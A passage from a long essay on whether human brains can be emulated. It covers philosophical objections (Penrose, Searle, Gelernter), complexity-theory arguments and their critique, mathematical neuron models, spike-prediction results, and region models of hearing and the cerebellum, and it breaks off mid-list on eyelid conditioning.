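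In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the brain's warm environment would destroy the quantum states Penrose's theory needs within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a spike takes about 10⁻³ seconds. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions, calculated a time between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, and suggested ways cells might protect the states for longer. Even if they are right, they still need evidence that the collapse of these states is non-computable and that thinking depends on it. Penrose's view is possible, but there seems to be little reason to believe it unless his argument from Gödel's theorem works.

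### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's objection is different because it would apply even to a perfect simulation. In his 1980 paper, he imagines sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to assemble replies as good as a native speaker's. Searle says he still understands none of the Chinese, and that a computer is in the same position because it also only manipulates symbols according to rules. He concludes that running a program can't be enough to produce understanding.

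Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so it doesn't count against strong AI in Kurzweil's sense. Searle also pointed out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. A simulated pocket calculator does give correct sums, however, because a sum is information and a simulation can produce information. The same is true of a theorem or a medical diagnosis. But a simulation may not produce the feeling of pain, just as it doesn't make anyone wet.

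Kurzweil debated machine consciousness with the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter at MIT (*Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness*, KurzweilAI, 2006). Kurzweil distinguished consciousness as outward performance, such as humour or convincing emotion, from subjective experience. He thought science could study the first, but that no one could build a detector for the second without making philosophical assumptions. He argued that Searle's picture of a man with some rules is misleading, because a rulebook that could answer unexpected questions in Chinese would be extremely complex. He also applied Searle's argument to the brain, saying that if shuffling symbols can't produce understanding, it is hard to see why a neuron's shuffling of chemicals should.

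Gelernter replied that software differs from a brain because people can separate it from the machine that runs it. He said he could execute any program by hand. He could imagine this producing "powerful unconscious intelligence", but saw no reason why it should create a new conscious being. Kurzweil had emphasised that a brain-like computer would do trillions of things at once. Gelernter answered that one old PC could run the same processes one at a time, more slowly, so running them in parallel adds speed but nothing fundamentally new.

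Gelernter also compared consciousness to ultramarine, a blue pigment that painters once got only from lapis lazuli, an expensive stone. Nobody could know that another source was possible until French chemists found one. He thought that consciousness might likewise depend on the brain's chemistry, and that anyone who claimed otherwise had to demonstrate it. His example helps separate the two questions. The artificial pigment works because it has essentially the same chemistry as the natural one, but a painter who just needs a strong blue can use cobalt blue, which has a different chemistry.

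### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers and others have tested these positions with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with an electronic device that responds to every incoming signal and affects its neighbours as the old cell did, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. (Researchers have connected electronic neurons to living circuits, though only in small numbers.) The surgeons then replace the remaining neurons one by one.

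If every device does its job, the muscles receive the same signals they would have received from the original brain, so the person talks and acts the same way. Anyone who denies this has to say that some neuron does a job that no device could do. Penrose would say so if the device were a computer. Landgrebe and Smith could say that nobody could measure each cell well enough to specify its replacement. The job is larger than passing on spikes, since neurons also respond to hormones and grow new synapses, and a device that couldn't do these things might work for a minute but fail over a year.

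Searle can accept that behaviour would stay the same, but he has to say what might happen to consciousness. In one possibility he describes in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the patient's experience gradually shrinks. The patient is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object in front of him. This is hard to accept, because the devices do everything the neurons did, so nothing in the new brain's activity corresponds to the wish to cry out. Searle could say instead that the experience fades without the patient noticing, but then someone who is thinking clearly would be entirely wrong about whether he can see colours or feel pain. Or consciousness could vanish all at once, in which case replacing a single neuron out of 86 billion would end it.

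Chalmers concludes that consciousness most likely survives, because it depends on how a system's parts interact and not on what they are made of. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China exchanging radio messages in the pattern of neurons in a brain. Chalmers's view is awkward too, because it implies that this whole arrangement would be conscious if there were enough people and they copied the pattern in enough detail.

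The thought experiment also doesn't yet cover computer programs. A brain made of electronic devices is still a physical network with a part for each neuron, and Searle might grant it a mind while denying one to software. The surgeons could extend the experiment by replacing two neighbouring devices with a single chip that simulates both, then merging more until one computer simulates the whole brain and connects to the nerves. The behaviour would again stay the same, and if Searle denied that the computer had a mind, he would have to say which merger removed it.

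Many specialists find conscious software plausible. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median estimate of the probability that computer systems can, in principle, have subjective experience was 90%. Respondents judged brain simulations the most likely type of system to have it. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously. Whether software can be conscious matters to anyone who hopes to go on living as an upload.

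### The proof that human-like behaviour is unlearnable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking is a form of computation but claims to prove that nobody can feasibly recreate it. The paper describes a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects error-free examples of situations and how people behave in them. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, to find a program below some maximum size whose behaviour is human-like.

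The standard Ingenia has to meet is very low. If there are a thousand possible behaviours and people might display ten of them in a given situation, a program that picks at random will be right 1% of the time. Her program has to beat this by only a small margin, and her method needs only a modest chance of finding such a program. The margin and the chance may both shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1/*nᵈ* for some fixed *d*, where *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation.

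Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. Their proof, like most of its kind, relies on assumptions that computer scientists believe but have not proved. If a method's running time doubled with every extra bit, for example, a situation of 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ steps. A machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

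The proof is by contradiction and uses a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. Someone receives a stream of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a small, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. The task is to decide which is true. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on the labelled strings several times and test the resulting programs on new ones. If the best of them clearly beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist; otherwise, none would. She would then have a fast solution to Hirahara's problem, which is impossible, so she has no such method.

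Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that seem human but differ from people in exponentially many situations. They add that working piece by piece won't help, because if engineers could quickly model each mental capacity and quickly join the models, they would have a fast method for the whole problem, which the proof rules out.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues addresses a different problem from learning human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the data as examples of human behaviour, but their proof needs a method that works on data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. These sources include cryptographic hash functions, which are designed to scramble their input so thoroughly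 that nobody can feasibly learn the rule from examples. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the things that no method can learn.

Guerzhoy points out that if the reasoning worked, it would also prove that computers can't learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, which they learned to do in 2012. It would even prove that they can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Photographs and human behaviour are both highly structured, and a learning method that starts with suitable assumptions about this structure can succeed where a general method would fail. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is among the cases that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy's criticism seems correct, but he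 doesn't claim to have shown that human-like behaviour is easy to learn, so the question remains open.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from the existence of people. If no feasible physical process can produce creatures with human-level language, then either Earth was extremely lucky or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are intractable. He finds the second easier to believe. But the selection effect described by Shulman and Bostrom makes luck harder to dismiss. Evolution also didn't learn from recorded samples of human behaviour, so its success doesn't contradict a theorem about learning from them.

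Even if the proof were sound, it would not apply to copying a brain, because Ingenia sees only people's behaviour, not their brains. Although nobody can work out the hash function's rule from examples of its inputs and outputs, anyone with the circuit diagram of a chip that computes it can build another. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that an algorithm for human behaviour exists, so they dispute only whether engineers can find it from behaviour.

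Other research comes closer to reverse engineering. *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes work by Patricia Rich and colleagues on a second imaginary scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who knows something about a system's inner workings as well as its behaviour. They prove that inferring which cognitive processes explain the behaviour can still be intractable for her. Ozkirli (2025) similarly argues in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* that complexity may explain why neuroscientists have found so few robust links between brain measurements and behaviour. This difficulty is more serious for Kurzweil than Ingenia's problem, because he thinks people have to understand the brain before they can copy it. But an inference that is intractable in general can be manageable in particular cases. Researchers did work out the delay-and-compare rule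 for detecting motion, and they tested it successfully on animals. The proof doesn't show how much of the brain is as tractable as that circuit.

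## Mathematical models of single neurons

Kurzweil asked why engineers who have already simulated neurons could not simulate a hundred billion of them. He assumed that the simulations of single neurons were good. Modellers have built two main kinds of neuron model. A functional model reproduces what a neuron does with its inputs without representing its internal biology. A biophysical model represents the mechanism, such as the channels in the membrane and the voltage across it. Researchers have tested both kinds against living cells, and biophysical models, though more detailed, haven't always done better.

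### The threshold unit

The neurophysiologist McCulloch and the logician Pitts published the simplest model of a neuron in 1943. A neuron either fires or doesn't, so they treated each spike like a statement that is either true or false. In their model, time advances in steps and every input is on or off. A unit fires at the next step if the number of active excitatory inputs reaches its threshold and no inhibitory input is active.

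A unit with two excitatory inputs and a threshold of 2 fires only when both inputs are active, so it computes "A and B". With a threshold of 1, it computes "A or B". A unit with a threshold of 0 fires at every step unless an inhibitory input A stops it, so it computes "not A". These three operations are enough to express any logical combination of true-or-false statements, so a network of threshold units can compute any such combination.

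Later modellers gave each input a weight. A unit with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *θ* fires if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ ≥ *θ*. A single such unit can't compute "A or B, but not both". It must not fire when neither input is active, so *θ* must be above zero. It must fire when either input is active alone, so each weight must be at least *θ*. But then the weights add up to at least 2*θ*, so the unit also fires when both inputs are active. Two layers of units can compute it, and many people assumed that the brain would also need more than one neuron.

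### Integrate-and-fire neurons

A threshold unit has no voltage and no memory of inputs that arrived a moment ago. The integrate-and-fire neuron has both. It goes back to the French physiologist Louis Lapicque, who in 1907 treated the membrane as an electrical component that stores charge and slowly leaks it. The modern equation is

*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + *RI*

where *V* is the voltage above its resting level, *I* is the input current and *R* is the resistance of the membrane. The time constant *τ* measures how slowly charge leaks away. The input pushes the voltage up towards *RI* while the leak pulls it back towards zero. When *V* reaches the threshold, the modeller records a spike and resets *V* to zero. The equation doesn't describe the spike itself.

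Suppose the time constant is 20 milliseconds, the resistance is 100 megohms, the input is a steady 0.25 nanoamps and the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest. Then *RI* is 25 millivolts, and the voltage after *t* milliseconds is 25(1 − e^(−*t*/20)). It reaches 9.8 millivolts after 10 milliseconds and 15.8 after 20. It crosses the threshold when e^(−*t*/20) falls to 0.2, at *t* = 20 ln 5, or about 32 milliseconds. The cycle then repeats, so the neuron fires about 31 times a second.

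With twice the current, the neuron fires about 98 times a second. With less than 0.2 nanoamps, the voltage levels off below the threshold and the neuron never fires. The model therefore reproduces Adrian's finding that a stronger stimulus makes a nerve fire faster. But it keeps firing at the same rate under a constant current, unlike many real neurons, which gradually fire more slowly.

### Hodgkin and Huxley's account of the spike

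The Cambridge physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley explained the spike in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction* (1952). They described the giant axon of the squid, which is about half a millimetre thick, wide enough for an experimenter to slide an electrode inside.

Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp, a feedback circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage by supplying whatever current is needed. This current equals the current crossing the membrane. To separate the currents carried by different ions, they also recorded in seawater with choline in place of sodium. They found that when the voltage is raised, the membrane starts conducting sodium very quickly, but only briefly. It starts conducting potassium more slowly and continues for as long as the voltage stays up.

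Their equation for the total current through a patch of membrane is

*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *g*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₖ) + *g*ₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) + *g*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which has capacitance *C*. The other terms are the currents carried by potassium, sodium, and a small leak of other ions. Each *g* is the maximum conductance for that current (the leak's is constant). Each bracket is the difference between the membrane voltage and the voltage at which that current would stop. *n*, *m* and *h* vary between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the conductance is in use.

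Each of these three quantities has its own equation. For *n* it is d*n*/d*t* = *α*(1 − *n*) − *βn*, where the rates *α* and *β* depend only on the voltage. *n* can be pictured as the chance that a gate is open, with potassium crossing only where four gates are open together. Potassium conductance rises after a delay but starts to fall immediately. Four gates would behave this way because all of them must open before potassium can flow, but closing any one stops it. In one axon, raising the voltage by 109 millivolts increased the potassium conductance about 86-fold, which corresponds to *n* rising from 0.315 to 0.961. A fifth or sixth power of *n* would have fitted the delay slightly better, but Hodgkin and Huxley decided the improvement wasn't worth the extra complication.

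These equations produce a spike. A small rise in voltage increases *m*, which lets sodium in. The sodium raises the voltage further, which increases *m* again, so the voltage shoots up. Meanwhile *h* falls, which shuts off the sodium, and *n* rises, which lets potassium out, so the voltage drops back and briefly goes below its resting level. The axon can't easily fire again until *h* and *n* recover.

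Hodgkin and Huxley chose all the constants in their equations to fit the voltage-clamp recordings, without adjusting them to fit spikes. They then used the equations to calculate the shape and speed of a spike. To find the speed, they had to guess a value and work through the equation step by step. The voltage went towards infinity in one direction if the guess was too low and in the other if it was too high. The speed that brought the voltage back to rest was 18.8 metres a second, about 11% below the 21.2 they had measured in the same axon. They also calculated that the voltage had to rise about 6 millivolts to trigger a spike, against about 8 in the experiment. They could not explain why the calculated spike exchanged too much potassium.

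Hodgkin and Huxley warned against reading too much into this success. They thought very different equations would probably have worked as well, so the agreement was no evidence that the gates existed. Biologists later identified the channels and found that the potassium channel does have four similar parts, but the equations had predicted spikes decades earlier. This supports Kurzweil's view that a modeller can get a part of the brain right without describing every molecule in it, at least for what the equations cover. They describe the short-term behaviour of an axon removed from a squid. They leave out the pumping of sodium back out of the axon, without which it would eventually run down.

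### Cutting a dendrite into pieces

The voltage in a dendrite can differ a great deal from place to place, so one equation for the whole cell isn't enough. The neuroscientist Wilfrid Rall developed the standard solution from the late 1950s. The modeller cuts the branching tree into compartments, each short enough to have nearly the same voltage throughout. Every compartment has its own equation:

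*C*ᵢ d*V*ᵢ/d*t* = synaptic currents − channel currents + Σ(*V*ⱼ − *V*ᵢ)/*R*ᵢⱼ

The last term adds up the currents from the neighbouring compartments. If one compartment is 10 millivolts above the next and the resistance between them is 100 megohms, 0.1 nanoamps flows from the first to the second. A computer solves all the equations together in small time steps.

In such a model, a signal from a distant branch reaches the cell body late, weakened and spread out, so the order of the inputs matters. If synapses along a branch become active one after another from the tip inwards, each adds its effect to a signal already passing by, and the voltage at the cell body rises higher than it would in the opposite order. Rall predicted this in 1964, and Tiago Branco and colleagues demonstrated it in living cortical neurons in 2010. A single branch can therefore do something similar to the delay-and-compare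 circuit that detects motion.

Some dendrites can also compute "A or B, but not both", which a single threshold unit can't. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of what dendrites contribute to computing, describes pulses in dendrites that depend on calcium channels. These pulses are largest when the stimulus only just reaches the threshold and weaken as it gets stronger, so a branch can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together.

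Compartmental models can include all of this, but doing so makes them complex. A widely used model of a large pyramidal cell in the rat's cortex, which Etay Hay and colleagues published in 2011, has a dozen types of ion channel in each dendritic compartment. Simulating the whole cell involves thousands of equations, and the modeller has to find values for their constants.

### Predicting the spikes of real neurons

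In 2007 a group of neuroscientists started a competition to find out which models best predict the behavior of real neurons. An experimenter injected a fluctuating current into a neuron several times and recorded its spikes. Contestants fitted their models to part of the data, then had to predict when the neuron had fired in the rest, given only the current.

*The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition* (Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues, 2008) describes the competition's first two years. The neurons were pyramidal cells from slices of cortex, and for the main task a predicted spike counted only if it came within two milliseconds of a real one. Integrate-and-fire models with one extra variable, such as one that raises the threshold after a spike, performed best. In 2009 the competition received 33 entries, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How good are neuron models?* (2013).

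*Can We Predict Every Spike?* (Naud and Gerstner, 2012) explains the 2009 scores. The organisers counted the model's spikes that fell within four milliseconds of the neuron's, subtracted the number expected by chance and scaled the result so that a perfect match scored 1. Suppose a neuron and a model each fire 100 times in 20 seconds, and 70 of the model's spikes match. A model firing at random at that rate would match about 4, so the score is (70 − 4)/(100 − 4), or about 0.69.

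The organisers then divided this score by the neuron's reliability. When an experimenter repeats the same current, the neuron doesn't fire at exactly the same moments, so no model can match every recording perfectly. If two recordings from the neuron in the example scored 0.8 against each other, the model's final score would be 0.69/0.8, or about 86%. Naud and Gerstner interpret this as the fraction of predictable spikes, not of all spikes, that the model predicts.

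The winning model in the 2009 competition, which scored 76.2%, was an integrate-and-fire neuron with a moving threshold. Each spike raised the threshold by three jumps, which decayed with time constants of 10, 50 and 200 milliseconds. Its designers fitted only the sizes of these jumps to the competition data. A plain integrate-and-fire neuron scored no more than 38%, so the moving threshold at least doubled the score. It helps because it makes the model fire more slowly after a burst of spikes, as real neurons do.

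Few people entered biophysical models in the competition. The most detailed models had close to a hundred parameters, which are hard to fit. One biophysical model submitted after the deadline would have come third. Naud and Gerstner conclude that the simple models did as well as the biophysical ones, if not slightly better. They write that the best later models predict 75% to 100% of the predictable spikes.

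These results are impressive, but the test was fairly narrow. The current went directly into the cell body, so the models did not have to predict how dendrites would process thousands of separate inputs, only how the cell body turns its total current into spikes. Other parts of the competition were broader. One included current injected into a dendrite. In another, contestants predicted the spikes of a cell in the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, from the spikes of the retinal cell that drives it. El-Laithy and Bogdan (2010) won that part with an integrate-and-fire neuron and a synapse whose strength varied with spike timing, and they describe its predictions as reliable. None of these tests ran long enough to show whether a model would still be accurate after a week of learning.

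A single competition neuron might also be unusually easy or hard to predict. In 2018 Corinne Teeter and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Brain Science published integrate-and-fire models of 645 mouse neurons at several levels of detail. The more complex versions, which added features such as a moving threshold, better predicted responses to currents not used for fitting. The Allen recordings also used current injected into the cell body, so the same question about dendrites remains open.

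### How complicated is one neuron?

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) addressed the dendrites directly. They simulated Hay's pyramidal cell with random spikes arriving at synapses all over its dendrites, and recorded its output every millisecond. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict that output from the incoming spikes, to find how large a network was needed. They did the same for some simpler targets.

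| Simulated target | Network that fitted it well |
| --- | --- |
| Integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses | one hidden unit |
| Single dendritic branch with nine synapses | one layer of 4 units |
| Pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors | one layer of 128 units |
| Complete pyramidal cell | seven layers with 128 channels each |

For the integrate-and-fire neuron, the trained weights faded exponentially for older inputs, and Beniaguev and colleagues could recover the neuron's exact time constant from them. For the complete cell, the seven-layer network explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage at the cell body. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it rated the first as more likely to contain a spike 99.1% of the time. That is less perfect than it sounds, because almost every millisecond has no spike, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. With the simple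 neuron, for example, the chosen settings produced false alarms in 0.2% of the milliseconds without a spike, or about two a second. The neuron itself fired roughly that often, though many of the false alarms may have been near misses.

The most informative comparison in the table is between the last two rows, which show the effect of removing NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. These receptors are channels that open in response to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, but they pass much current only if the voltage around them is already raised. One active synapse can therefore strengthen the effect of its neighbours, and this lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the receptors, leaving a faster kind of glutamate receptor, one hidden layer was enough to model the cell. So most of the cell's complexity came from one mechanism that biologists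 already understood fairly well.

*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) reports that matching one cortical neuron takes a deep network of five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the Hebrew University brain research centre where the work was done, puts the equivalent at 600 to 900 of the usual simple units. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that these figures are upper limits, because their training might have missed a smaller network that would do as well. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the fit was already almost as good with four layers, and the seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable parameters.

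Later work has greatly lowered the limit. In a 2024 machine learning conference paper, Aaron Spieler and colleagues designed an artificial unit with several internal memories that fade at different speeds. It matched the same simulated cell with fewer than ten thousand adjustable parameters, about a thousandth as many as the seven-layer network. That network apparently needed much of its size to reconstruct the cell's slow memory from a record of past inputs. The number of layers needed therefore depends as much on the type of network as on the neuron.

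In a late 2024 preprint, Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, working with the Hebrew University group, used the method to compare species. They measured how hard it was for a network of fixed design to imitate different simulated cells. Human pyramidal cells were harder to imitate than rat ones, mainly because of their larger and differently branched dendrites and the properties of their NMDA receptors. If that is right, modellers can't assume that a simplification tested on a rat neuron will work as well on a human one.

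All these networks imitate a simulation rather than a living cell, so even a perfect copy of Hay's model would lack anything important that the model leaves out. The work still shows that a functional model can replace a biophysical one with little loss, and Beniaguev and colleagues found that theirs ran several orders of magnitude faster. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* took a similar approach with a different kind of network, which also reproduced the way NMDA receptors boost inputs that arrive close together.

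Huang, Westover and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence without Restriction Surpassing Human Intelligence with Probability One*, extend the idea to the whole brain. They treat every neuron and synapse as a function that turns inputs into outputs, continuous except for occasional jumps. They argue that an AI component could approximate each one as closely as desired, and that replacing them all in sequence would produce a twin of the brain with arbitrarily small error. Like the approximation theorem that Landgrebe and Smith discussed, this theoretical argument doesn't show that anyone could find the right components. Beniaguev and colleagues could generate as much training data as they wanted because their neuron was simulated, but nobody can record every input to a living neuron along with its output, let alone for 86 billion of them.

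### Bell's objection

Replacing neurons with functional equivalents assumes that the neuron is a natural unit, and that a modeller can ignore its internal workings once the model reproduces its external behaviour. The computational neuroscientist Anthony Bell disputed this in 1999. He argued that engineers design a computer's hardware so that its physical details don't interfere with the logic. For example, a memory cell holds a 1 whether its voltage is slightly high or slightly low. Nobody designed the brain this way, and Bell saw no clean division in it between program and hardware. Molecules affect the behaviour of ion channels, channels affect spikes, and spikes affect which molecules the cell makes, so he thought it was a mistake to single out the neuron as the level where computing happens.

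Bell is right that the inside of a neuron affects what it does. In Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, the rates at which the gates open and close triple with every 10 degrees of warming. Their calculated spike was much shorter at 18.5°C than at 6°C, while warming a laptop by the same amount doesn't change its answers. Hodgkin and Huxley accounted for this by multiplying the rates by a factor that depends on temperature. Once modellers know how a physical condition affects the cell, they can include that effect in the equations.

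The spike-prediction results also suggest that often only the combined effect of a neuron's internal parts matters. A pyramidal cell contains a vast number of molecules, yet a model with three fitted parameters predicted three quarters of its predictable spikes. Bell could answer that this result covers only seconds of activity in a slice of tissue. Over days, a neuron changes its synapses and channels, and the molecules involved may follow rules that no input–output model has captured. His objection therefore seems strongest against simple models of learning. It gives modellers a reason to include more of the cell, but no reason to think they can't model it.

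### Electronic neurons in a lobster

Another way to test a model is to connect it to living neurons and see whether the circuit still works. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, did this with the California spiny lobster. A group of 14 neurons produces a rhythm that drives the muscles at the rear of the lobster's stomach. The neurons fire in bursts, one type after another.

In 2000 Attila Szücs and colleagues reported on an electronic neuron, an analogue circuit built to reproduce the bursts of certain living neurons. They connected it to living neurons through an artificial synapse that passed signals in both directions. Adding the electronic neuron restored the normal rhythm in neural circuits that had lost it. The result depended on the strength and sign of the connection, which the experimenters could adjust.

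In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil said that the biological neurons in the San Diego experiments had accepted their electronic peers and that the network could perform the same kinds of task as before. He called the results "not definitive", but thought they suggested that the models were pretty close. That seems a fair judgement about the rhythm. The experiments are the closest real case to the thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons one by one. But they involved a few cells in a circuit that repeats one pattern, so they give little indication of how replacement would affect a circuit that stores memories.

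### Different parameters, the same behaviour

Later work on the same type of circuit shows that restoring the rhythm is also an easier test than it appears. In 2004 Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, Astrid Prinz and Dirk Bucher simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell model of the stomach circuit in lobsters and crabs, varying the properties of the cells and the strengths of the synapses. Hundreds of thousands of versions produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals, and some of these had very different parameters from one another. Marder's group also found variation in living crabs, where the number of channels of a given type in the same identified neuron could differ two- to fourfold between animals.

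The integrate-and-fire neuron shows how this can happen. The neuron in the earlier example had a resistance of 100 megohms and a threshold of 20 millivolts. A neuron with a resistance of 200 megohms and a threshold of 40 millivolts reaches its threshold at the same moment, whatever the current, because its voltage is also doubled. Someone who saw only the current and the spikes could not tell the two neurons apart.

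Because many combinations of parameters produce the same behaviour, an engineer who only wants a working circuit can use any of them. This also helps explain how brains survive so much variation. But it makes it risky to combine average measurements of different properties taken from different animals, as modellers often do. Marder and colleagues tested averaging in 2002 on a set of simulated neurons that each fired one spike per burst. A neuron built from the set's average values fired three. The successful combinations formed a curved region, and their average lay outside it, much as the average of the points on a ring lies in the empty middle.

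The difficulty is worse for someone trying to emulate a particular brain, because two models that behave identically under normal conditions may behave differently when the conditions change. Suppose a drug lowers the threshold of both integrate-and-fire neurons by 10 millivolts. With the original input of 0.25 nanoamps, the first now fires every 10 milliseconds and the second every 18. Their identical firing before the drug would not have shown a modeller which one matched the real neuron.

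The example also suggests a remedy, since giving the drug reveals which neuron is which. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that recording real neurons without intervening is often not enough to determine a model's parameters. They recommend switching chosen neurons on or off and measuring how the others respond. Researchers can already do this in small animals with light, after making the chosen neurons sensitive to it.

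## Models of brain regions: hearing, the cerebellum and the hippocampus

Even with a good model of a neuron, engineers would still have to work out how to connect billions of them. Kurzweil thought they could avoid much of this difficulty by modelling whole regions of the brain. *Achieving the Software of Human Intelligence*, the fourth chapter of his 2005 book, describes several models that he said already worked. The most important covered hearing, the cerebellum and the hippocampus.

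### When a region is simpler than its parts

Kurzweil supports his claim that a brain region can be simpler to model than one of its neurons by comparing the brain to the pancreas and to electronics. The equations for one real transistor are complicated, but a few formulas describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers. A few pages can describe the instructions that a whole computer follows.

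The comparisons with the pancreas and the multiplier work for different reasons. In the pancreas, the differences between cells largely cancel out. If a million cells each release an amount of insulin that varies independently by 30%, the total varies by only about 0.03%. The transistors in a multiplier do different jobs, and one faulty transistor can make the answer wrong. The circuit is easy to describe because engineers built it to follow a rule they already knew, and chose parts that still work when the voltage changes slightly. As Bell objected, nobody designed the brain this way. A modeller therefore can't assume that a brain region follows a short rule, but has to find one and test it.

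A simple design can hold contents that have no short description. Every cell in a memory chip works the same way, but if the chip holds a billion random bits, nobody can describe its contents in much less than a billion bits. By contrast, a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs, and one formula covers them all. A brain region that has learned something is partly like the memory chip. A short model might describe how the region learns, but not what it has learned. Such a model could be enough to build a new machine and train it, but not to upload a person's memories.

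### Watts's model of hearing

Lloyd Watts and his colleagues modelled the route that sound takes into the brain. It begins in the cochlea, a coiled tube in the inner ear, where high frequencies vibrate one end most and low frequencies the other. The auditory nerve carries the resulting signals to the brainstem, where several groups of neurons analyse them at the same time. Watts's software follows this route with five parallel paths. He based it on studies of the types of neuron in each region and the connections between them. Each part of the software performs the transformation that physiologists attribute to a region, without simulating individual neurons.

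For example, the model calculates where a sound comes from. A sound from the right reaches the right ear up to about 0.6 milliseconds before the left, because it travels roughly 20 centimetres further round the head to reach the left ear. Neurons in one part of the brainstem respond to this delay, and neurons nearby respond to the difference in loudness. Watts's software calculates both. In chickens, different neurons respond to different delays, much as in the circuit that detects motion. Experiments on guinea pigs and gerbils since 2001 suggest that mammals measure the delay differently. A program that only has to report the correct delay can ignore the difference between these two methods.

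According to Kurzweil, the model matched subtle results from experiments on human listeners, such as masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one. It could also pick out one speaker from background noise. Kurzweil (2006) acknowledged that such tests don't prove the models perfect, but thought they showed how quickly scientists could turn data into mathematics.

He also described the model as covering 15 regions of the auditory cortex, which seems to be a mistake, because the regions his book describes lie between the ear and the cortex. In *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway*, Watts (2012) claimed a good understanding by 2003 of only the cochlea and the brainstem, whose processes computer models ran in isolation. Researchers were still working out how the cortex separates mixed sounds and understands speech. The model therefore covered how sound is prepared for the cortex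 but left out most of what the cortex does with it.

Even so, the work was useful. Watts (2007) wrote in *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* that scientists knew enough to begin building "a machine that can hear like a human being". By then his company, Audience, had a more modest product that used two microphones to reduce noise in mobile phone calls. A caller's voice is much louder at the microphone near the mouth, while distant noise is about equally loud at both, so software can separate the voice from the noise by comparing the two signals. Apple later used one of Audience's chips in the iPhone 4.

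Kurzweil (2007) said that copying early stages of hearing had also greatly improved his own speech recognition program. Later systems kept little of this. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, first divides sound into 80 frequency bands spaced roughly according to how people perceive pitch. A network trained on 680,000 hours of recordings then turns the result into text. Other systems learn directly from the sound wave, without this first step.

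### How the cerebellum learns to blink

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains more than half of the brain's neurons. It coordinates movements and improves them with practice. The same arrangement of a few types of neuron repeats throughout the cerebellum, so it is a good candidate for a simple model.

Signals about the body and the outside world reach the cerebellum on mossy fibres, which excite a huge number of tiny granule cells. These excite the much larger Purkinje cells. Each Purkinje cell receives about 200,000 inputs from granule cells and one powerful input from a climbing fibre. The Purkinje cells inhibit deeper neurons, which send the cerebellum's output to the rest of the brain.

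David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that this circuit learns, with the climbing fibre providing the teaching signal. In their models, the granule cells turn each situation into a distinctive pattern of activity, and when the climbing fibre fires, it changes whichever granule-cell synapses are active around that time. Marr thought these synapses would get stronger, while Albus thought they would get weaker. In 1982 Masao Ito and colleagues found evidence that they get weaker.

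Michael Mauk, Javier Medina and their colleagues at the University of Texas built a simulation of this circuit with more than ten thousand neurons and three hundred thousand synapses. They took the properties of the cells from many earlier studies, and a computer wired them together at random within rules about which types connect. They tested it on eyelid conditioning, in which an experimenter repeatedly plays a tone and then blows a puff of air at the eye. After one or two hundred trials, a person closes the eye on hearing the tone. The circuit learns this as follows:

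1. The tone excites granule cells through the mossy fibres. Other cells inhibit some of them, and the set of active granule cells changes as the tone continues.
2. The puff makes the climbing fibre fire, which weakens the synapses from the granule cells that were active just before it.
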